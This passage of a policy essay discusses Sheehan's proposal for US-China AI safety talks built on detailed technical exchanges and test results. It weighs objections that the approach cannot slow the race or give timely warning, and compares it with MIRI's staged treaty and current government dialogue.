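Americans shouldn't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk very seriously, and none of this requires them to. Sheehan argues that in a detailed discussion, people can often tell whether the other side has thought hard about a risk and worked on safeguards. Such discussions could therefore provide better evidence of Chinese concern than speeches do. He also rules out trading chips for Chinese safety improvements. He thinks a government that improves safety only as a concession will do it badly, and that Americans should walk away if Chinese officials want only such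 a trade. Under this approach, if Americans were wrong about Beijing, they would waste a few meetings and perhaps give away some technical knowledge.

One objection is that this approach is too weak, because each government also wants to win and nothing in the approach limits how fast either one develops AI. If learning to control superintelligence takes much longer than building it, two well-informed governments could exchange test results and still end in disaster.

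Sheehan accepts that the approach "might well prove insufficient", in which case the countries would have to adapt quickly. But he argues that they have to start somewhere and that setting impossibly ambitious goals at the outset is also risky. He also doubts that binding agreements with real force are possible at present, and the September summit supports that view. His argument is weakest on adapting quickly, which assumes that governments will get a warning in time. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a government that waits for clear signs may wait too long.

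The two sides disagree less about what to do first. MIRI's treaty has a staged version that also begins with transparency and confidence-building measures. Government policy is close to this starting point too. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue with China covers testing and incidents without any commitment to slow down. Sheehan's approach would also require each government to make its own companies' models safer, which governments can't do just by exchanging test methods.
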